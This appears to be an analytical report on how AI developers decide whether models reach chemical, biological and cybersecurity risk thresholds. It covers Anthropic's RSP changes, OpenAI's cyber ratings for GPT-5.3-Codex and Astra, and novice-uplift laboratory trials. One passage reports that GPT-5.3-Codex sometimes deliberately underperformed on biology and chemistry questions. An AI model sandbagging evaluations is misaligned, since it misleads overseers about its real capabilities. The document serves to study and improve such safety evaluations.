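Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* still uses a safety framework built around critical capability levels, and one of the areas it covers is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The company also kept its alert threshold. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of technology companies' documents, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold in cybersecurity but not the critical level.

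Anthropic changed its rule much more. By February 2026 it had spent nine months applying ASL-3 to models whose status it could not determine. Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

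The company also described a drawback of precautionary ratings that their advocates tend to leave out. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act, but its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for such action. A developer can add safeguards to its own product when it is unsure they are needed, but persuading a competitor to do the same is much harder.

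On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against the production of known chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. The argument now concerns the risk that remains with safeguards in place rather than whether the model lacks a capability. Anthropic has also replaced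 its promise to act as though a model had passed a threshold with Risk Reports, published every three to six months, that discuss whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds.

For known weapons, this has made little practical difference because the safeguards have stayed on, but Anthropic's descriptions of its models have become firmer. It now uses "CB-1" for the ability to help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" this capability, and it used the same wording for Claude Opus 5. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, it wrote that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Taken literally, that is the first designation in this series of Claude models based on demonstrated capability, but it may be a looser wording of the same precaution. Anthropic considered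 the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to people who otherwise could not develop such weapons, though with some uncertainty.

In May 2025, Anthropic confidently ruled out the next level, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

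Two weeks before that release, Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2. The threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic accepted that its models may give relevant actors significant help, but found that the models did not meet the new definition. On wording alone, Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes very close to the old definition.

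Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more accurately. There is a case for that, because if the main barrier to a novel weapon is that only a few hundred people know how to design one, a model that replaces the missing specialist is more dangerous than one that saves a team some time. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version covers only substitution for a specialist and not other ways a model could contribute. His objection is reasonable, because a team might succeed through many smaller kinds of help without the model replacing anyone. Even if the new definition is better, it raised the threshold just as a model was approaching it.

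Later ratings build on the one for Mythos 5. Anthropic assessed that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. That comparison can be no more certain than the judgment about Mythos 5.

Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. The outside group MCNAIR examined the published evidence in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* and noted that the assessment depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of first appeared with Opus 4.8 in May 2026.

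In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold lower than CB-2, so it acted as though the model had. In 2026, it was uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, but it judged that the model fell short and kept its existing biological safeguards. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to show that Mythos 5.1 was sufficiently far below the threshold, and a somewhat uncertain judgment might not have been enough.

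## OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra

OpenAI gave its clearest explanation of a precautionary rating in cybersecurity, not biology. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In August it could not rule out that a later model, Astra, had reached Critical. Only 25 days later, it announced that Astra had reached that level.

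A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks by automating either complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. Both criteria concern what the model can do itself, whereas the biology threshold concerns what a novice can do with the model's help.

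### Three tests that a High model should pass

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It matched one test to each skill. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex:

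| Test | What it measures | What counts as success | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Solving professional-level competition puzzles | At least one success in 12 attempts | About equal | About equal |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency in finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications | Average success over 3 attempts | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Complete operations in an emulated network | At least one success in 16 attempts | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

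All three tests are easier than real cyberattacks. The puzzles have solutions planned in advance, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the emulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. For these reasons, OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

OpenAI's three tests are rule-out tests, like most of Anthropic's. A model that fails any of them is not High, but passing all three only removes OpenAI's reason for saying that a model is below High.

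Two months earlier, OpenAI had applied the same rule to GPT-5.2-Codex and rated it below High. In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reasoned that the model was too inconsistent for someone running attacks at scale, who could not tolerate a pattern of even occasional mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer make that argument. It concluded that it could not rule out High and applied the safeguards.

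### How much a pass or a failure should change the estimate

A made-up example shows why the two results differ so much in strength as evidence. Suppose that before any testing, OpenAI thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being High. A High model would pass the tests 98% of the time, and a model below High 50% of the time.

Of 1,000 models in this position, 200 would be High, and 196 of those would pass. Of the 800 that are not High, 400 would pass. High models would therefore make up about 33% of the 596 that pass (196 models) and about 1% of the 404 that fail (4 models). A pass roughly doubles the odds that a model is High, while a failure divides them by 25.

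After a pass, this model is still twice as likely to be below High as to be High. So a company can believe that a model probably lacks the capability and still say that it can't rule it out. OpenAI has not published its probabilities, so readers can't tell whether its doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex was closer to 5% or to 50%.

The result depends heavily on the two pass rates. Keeping the starting probability at 20% gives:

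| Pass rate if High | Pass rate if not High | Chance of High after a pass | Chance of High after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| 98% | 5% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 95% | 21% | 9% |
| 70% | 50% | 26% | 13% |

A pass is strong evidence of the capability in the second row, where weaker models almost never pass, but almost no evidence in the third, where nearly every model does. OpenAI's tests quickly moved toward the third case, and by September 2026 OpenAI had retired its puzzles and CVE-Bench because its models had saturated them.

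In the last row, a High model often fails, perhaps because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. A failure then leaves a 13% chance that the model is High, which many people would consider too high to rule that out. The model could also fail on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on knowledge questions, for example in biology or chemistry, even when nobody had given it a reason to. Apollo did not report this for the three cybersecurity tests, but a developer that relies on failed tests needs to know that the model did not fail deliberately.

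Requiring a model to pass several tests adds a smaller problem. If a High model has a 98% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has about a 6% chance of failing at least one, and the developer would then wrongly rate it below High.

### Weak points in the rule

GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 87% and 90% on CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI linked to consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. Yet in the invented example, the difference between failing and passing moves the estimate from 1% to 33%. Treating a narrow failure as a plain failure discards the information that the model almost passed.

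GPT-5.3-Codex's improvement on the Cyber Range was more convincing. It solved 10 of the 11 older scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also solved two of the four new scenarios, and no earlier model had solved either of those two. But a scenario counts as solved if the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, so these results barely measure consistency, and OpenAI had marked GPT-5.2-Codex down for inconsistency. The Safety Advisory Group also considered other evidence, which may have shown a clearer difference. OpenAI's written account of the tests gives no pass mark for any of them.

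It is also doubtful that all three tests are necessary. A model meets the definition of High if it has either of two abilities, one of which is automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. A model that did this very well but couldn't navigate a large network would meet the definition and fail the Cyber Range. OpenAI would presumably answer that past attacks of both kinds required all three skills. But people planned those attacks, and a model might cause severe harm with a different mix of abilities.

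A model's rating depends as much on the choice of tests as on the pass marks. Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking ability of AI models, ran GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, its own test of long, multi-stage operations. The model solved none of the challenges. If OpenAI had counted CyScenarioBench among its necessary tests, GPT-5.3-Codex would have stayed below High.

Even so, the rule is an advantage over OpenAI's practice in biology, because a reader can see which results would have led to a lower rating. The biology cards contain no such rule. In the same document, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, but still treated the model as High in biology. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did so because it doesn't regard ProtocolQA as a test that a High model must pass or because it didn't believe the result.

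### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had met the Critical threshold. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal results and expert opinions. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, as High. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

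OpenAI does not say which results arrived after 7 August, but the published evidence contains much more than one high score. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on most tests:

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench, breaking software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
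| FrontierCyber, attacking current software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Evading detection and defences, average success | Irregular | 51% | 52% |

Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in part of a web browser. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated because Astra may have seen the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the testers had supplied, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

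The most direct evidence came from tests on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools, with up to 64 copies of the model working as subordinates. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a web browser. The specialists then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found flaws in a hardened operating system and gained full control of it from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

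Astra broke software that the software's developers had tried to protect, and the specialists could check that the attacks worked. This is stronger evidence than answering questions about hacking or solving a puzzle with a known solution. OpenAI therefore did not have to estimate what better elicitation might add. Unlike the rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, Astra's is based on demonstrated capability.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but says the observed capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra solved 63% of Irregular's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the seven in the most difficult group. It also broke into part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections.

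Both sets of results can be right. Irregular may have used a stricter meaning of "hardened", or given the model less time and fewer copies of itself to work with. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests show only what it did not achieve under those conditions, whereas one success in OpenAI's tests shows that the model could defeat a hardened system. But the definition of Critical requires exploits in *many* hardened systems. OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, and does not report how many such targets it tried. The evidence that Astra can defeat some hardened systems is very good, but concluding that it can defeat many still took judgment.

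### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later produced evidence on the other way a model can reach Critical, which is by planning new attacks from a general goal. It built Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and they had to find their own route.

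AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives 11 successes for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate were under about 76%, the chance of 11 successes in 11 runs would be below 5%.

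The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) presumably describes a fast run rather than a typical one.

Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company:

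- AISI disabled the models' safeguards. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but the public versions would not behave in the same way.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in security features because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
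- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking through the outer systems, as the designers had intended.

The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. But AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

Of these, the configuration error most weakens the case for the Critical rating, because it removed part of the hardening that the test was meant to include. It doesn't explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. The result still supports OpenAI's rating and is better evidence than a puzzle or a planted flaw, but the network had no defenders, so the test can't show whether Astra would have gone unnoticed. In Irregular's evasion tests, Astra succeeded only about half the time and did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests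 that it might have been noticed.

### What the precaution cost

The High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex mainly affected users. OpenAI monitored conversations, sent some risky requests to a less capable model, and asked people who often used the most sensitive abilities to verify their identity. The doubt about Astra also affected OpenAI's own work, because safeguards at the Critical level apply during development.

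On 7 August OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, strengthened protection for the model's weights and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. Over the following weeks it delayed parts of the model's development and its release. Other work on Astra continued, and OpenAI resumed the paused activities as they met the new requirements.

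OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks that summer, including some of Astra's, in response to the Hugging Face incident, not to the rating. It then held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it set higher safety and security standards for them. It restarted the main run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. The incident and the doubt about Critical called for many of the same controls, so nobody outside the company can separate their costs, and OpenAI has published no figure for either.

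Some burdens continued after the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring all of Astra's work with tools outside the company, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. These burdens came from the Critical rating itself, and OpenAI would have faced them even without a precautionary period.

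In hindsight, the precaution seems to have wasted little time or work, because the suspicion proved correct. OpenAI needed most of the new controls anyway, and it got 25 more days to build them than if it had waited for the finding. The extra time helps explain how OpenAI could release the model two days after announcing that it was Critical. If the suspicion had been wrong, the pauses and delays would have been largely wasted.

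The loss from a mistaken High rating, called *F* in the calculation for the gpt-oss models, depends on how long the doubt lasts. If a precaution causes a loss of *k* a week and the doubt lasts *t* weeks, *F* is roughly *k* × *t*. For Astra, *k* was high but *t* was under four weeks. In biology, the weekly loss is probably much lower, but OpenAI has been applying High safeguards since July 2025. A company can more easily accept a demanding precaution if it expects to resolve the doubt soon.

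### Why the doubt about Astra ended so quickly

The most likely reason is that testers can watch a model carry out a cyberattack in a controlled environment. One working attack on a hardened browser proves that the model can produce one, and a specialist can run it again to check. Novice uplift is a difference between two groups of people, so no single success can prove it. Measuring it takes participants, laboratories and months of work, and researchers can't let the participants make a real biological weapon.

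The ease of testing cybersecurity capability directly can't be the whole explanation, because a test settles the doubt only if it is demanding enough. OpenAI had not settled its doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex, and it was still uncertain a month later, when it rated GPT-5.4 Thinking High in cybersecurity. The High threshold mentions reasonably hardened targets, and OpenAI acknowledged in February that its Cyber Range did not represent one. It could in principle have had GPT-5.3-Codex work on real, hardened software for several days, as it later did with Astra, but it reported no such test.

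Astra also improved greatly on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had judged Sol to be below Critical, but Astra could break hardened systems unaided. A model that improves this much can pass through most of the undetermined band in one step. OpenAI's biology models had improved more slowly on laboratory troubleshooting, where scores barely moved for more than a year, and a series that approaches a threshold slowly will spend longer near it.

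The wording of the thresholds also affects how easily they can be tested. The Critical threshold in cybersecurity concerns what a model does without human intervention. If OpenAI had defined it by how much the model helps an inexperienced hacker, testing for it would have required human participants, as in biology. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so its test would not have shown whether a model met that definition. Defining the biology thresholds by what a model does alone would not make them easy to test, however. Critical in biology already includes a model that completes the whole process of making a threat by itself, and fully demonstrating that would create the danger the test is meant to prevent.

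Even in cybersecurity, a short test could show that a model had a capability but not that it lacked one. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours. If OpenAI had stopped the test after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure and had no way of knowing that the model would succeed five hours later.

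## Trials that measure how much a model helps novices

A randomised trial is the most direct way to test whether a model meets OpenAI's High threshold in biology. Researchers randomly assign novices to two groups, give one group the model, and compare how many in each group succeed at harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a real threat.

In the summer of 2025, when OpenAI gave its first two High ratings, the research non-profit Active Site was running a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to measure how much a model helps novices.

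### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

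All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use large language models (LLMs) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the 76 people in the control group. The LLM group had o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 from the start, and GPT-5 for roughly the last 12 sessions. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous answers.

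Participants received a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included some they did not need. They had no instructions or human help but could try each task as often as they liked. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the trial began, so they could not choose a more flattering one afterwards.

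That measure was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The trial fits the wording of the High threshold fairly well. Many participants had the basic technical background that OpenAI's definition of a novice assumes, and the internet without LLMs is close to the tools of 2021. The main mismatch is that OpenAI's hypothetical novice has unlimited access to those tools, while the participants had 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home.

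### What the LLM group achieved

Four participants with LLMs (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would be without them.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks:

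| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

The clearest sign of help was in growing cells. The LLM group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts, but the difference in success rates just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group, a significant difference (p = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, although about equal numbers left each group. It is also one of many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance.

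Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more of the LLM group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people attempted all the steps and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. A small advantage at the start would therefore show up in later steps too.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

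The researchers concluded that the LLMs of mid-2025 did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex laboratory work, but were associated with "a modest performance benefit". The first finding is based on the measure they had registered in advance, while the second is more tentative because it is based mostly on secondary and later analyses. Active Site likewise had "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

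The LLM helped novices less than experts had expected. Before the trial, specialists and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors wrote that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

### Large gains on written and computer-based tasks

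*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same period, found that LLMs gave far more help to novices working only at a computer. The researchers worked at SecureBio, universities and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. They gave 57 novices questions and problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use LLMs, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others could use only the internet.

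In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose with LLMs from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with LLMs, compared with 31.0% for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these results don't show that a novice with an LLM is as capable as a virologist.

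The gain is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from few people. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between using LLMs and working without them. They knew less biology than novices as OpenAI defines them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did the programming tasks, usually one each.

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded them. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25% on average and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. This result contributed to the decision to release the model with stronger safeguards. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials like this one had only 8 to 10 participants and tested one model at a time.

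A plan that gets most steps right can still fail because of one bad mistake, so its score is not its chance of working. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that even the best plan from a trial with an earlier model contained errors that would have made it fail in practice.

OpenAI ran the first large study of this kind, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students completed five written tasks with or without GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and with 25 people in each group the study could detect only very large effects. Comparing the biologists with the students is also unfair to the students, who had the ordinary GPT-4 and spent time trying to get around its refusals,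 while the biologists had a version that did not refuse.

### Why written gains shrink at the bench

A novice can do well on a written test by copying a correct answer from a model without understanding it. When an experiment goes wrong in a laboratory, the novice has to recognise the problem, describe it to the model, judge the reply and then follow the advice by hand, and the model's help can fail at any of these steps.

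Some of a model's help to novices is lost before lab work begins. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with LLMs scored 25% on a molecular biology test, while the best model working alone scored 49%. The novices did not always know which answer to trust. The same thing probably happened in Hong and colleagues' trial, where participants had to write their own questions, whereas the questions in written tests come from biologists who know which details matter.

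LLMs may also be a poor way to teach manual skills. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Four in ten people in the LLM group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But people who used LLMs more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use might not have helped.

The size of the gain also depends on how well people do without a model. On Zhang and colleagues' written questions, the control group got almost everything wrong, which left a lot of room for improvement. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the control group used ordinary web pages and videos to grow cells successfully. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks supports this explanation. In a long virology design problem, they gave every participant the most important scientific paper, and the LLM group did no better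 than the control group (53% against 58%). The advantage may have disappeared because nobody had to find the paper. However, an accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable.

A later analysis attributes the lack of uplift more to the models than to the participants' manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right materials from a supplied set. That step needs no manual skill, so an LLM should be good at it.

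The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 29 people had the right materials and a workable method in their final attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 16% for the whole LLM group.

The 29 may have been more capable than the others in every way, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. The figure also covers only the LLM group, so it helps explain why its members failed but not why they did no better than people without LLMs. Still, it is good evidence that lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so the researchers think a new trial could find that LLMs help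 more.

### What came of OpenAI's laboratory studies

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Experts and novices would carry out standard laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, a model that can see and speak. OpenAI said that written tasks do not fully capture laboratory work, because describing a technique is much easier than performing it on real samples. By June 2025, OpenAI was investing in novice studies that would also use harmless stand-in tasks.

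The closest published result is from a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI provided technical assistance and access to its models. Ten Los Alamos employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use o1, the predecessor of o3.

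On the first attempt, three people with o1 and one person without it completed all three days of work. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. A chemical test then confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without. Staff helped anyone who was stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the groups.

These numbers are almost no evidence of whether o1 helped. If it made no difference, chance would produce a result at least as favourable as four against three about half the time. The observations are more informative. The researchers had first tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech, but participants found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press red buttons on equipment that had none.

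OpenAI's other recent laboratory work concerns a model's own skill at biology rather than how well novices do with its help. In December 2025, OpenAI described a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 improved a laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data.

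### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising a trial's results would be if the model made no difference. If they would not be very surprising, the test has not found an effect. This can happen because the model has no effect or because the trial was too small to detect one.

Active Site's trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks, a gap large enough to detect with about 75 people in each group. But only 6.6% of the control group completed them. At that rate, if LLMs had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of a significant result. Even if LLMs had tripled the odds, the chance would have been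 73%.

Significance tests mainly protect against false alarms, but OpenAI wrote in 2024 that missing a real risk may be much worse than reporting one that isn't there. Loosening the test would produce more alarms, but it would not show when a developer can rule out a risk.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Researchers set this threshold, called the margin, in advance. A full equivalence test checks for large effects in both directions, but for safety only an increase in novices' success matters, so a one-sided version is enough. If a trial is too small to rule out such an increase, the result is inconclusive under this test, whereas an ordinary test may make it look reassuring.

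### How many novices it would take

Suppose 6% of novices can complete a task without a model, and a rise of five percentage points would matter. The researchers accept a 5% risk of wrongly ruling out a rise of that size. They also want an 80% chance of ruling it out if the model has no effect.

Let *b* be the success rate without the model and *δ* the margin. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

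*n* = 2 × *b* × (1 − *b*) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / *δ*²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Putting in the numbers gives 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 × 6.18 / 0.0025, or about 280 people per group.

The margin makes an enormous difference, because the formula divides by its square:

| Smallest rise that would matter | People needed per group |
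|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | About 70 |
| 5 percentage points | About 280 |
| 2 percentage points | About 1,740 |

Active Site's trial, with groups of 77 and 76 people, was large enough to rule out a rise of 10 points but had only about a quarter of the people needed to rule out a rise of 5. If LLMs had no effect, the trial would have had a little over a one-in-three chance of ruling out a 5-point rise.

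It came surprisingly close anyway, because the LLM group happened to do slightly worse than the control group. The simplest formula gives an upper limit of 4.9 points on the rise (one-sided, at 95% confidence), which just excludes 5. A method that works better with so few successes gives 5.4, which does not. (The ratio of 2.62 in the published interval looks larger partly because that interval is two-sided, and partly because the true rate without LLMs might be lower than 6.6%.)

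This should not count as excluding a five-point rise. If two more people in the LLM group had succeeded, the limit would have been between 8 and 9 points. Hong and colleagues also designed the trial to look for an improvement rather than exclude one, and they did not set a five-point margin in advance, which matters because a margin picked after seeing the results can be chosen to fit them.

Dropouts cause another difficulty. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Including people who stopped using the model dilutes any difference it made. This is cautious in a trial looking for a benefit, but in an equivalence test it makes it easier to conclude wrongly that the model made no meaningful difference. A trial designed to exclude uplift would need to show equivalence both with and without these participants.

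No formula determines the right margin, and OpenAI's term "meaningful" doesn't specify one because it is undefined. Nobody can work out how large a developer's trial should be until the developer chooses a margin.

### What a larger trial would still miss

Recruiting 280 people per group would reduce the role of luck, but the harmless tasks would still differ from real threats. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and let participants work on each task separately, so nobody had to combine the steps into one project. The virus they used can't replicate by itself and is generally easier to make than more dangerous ones.

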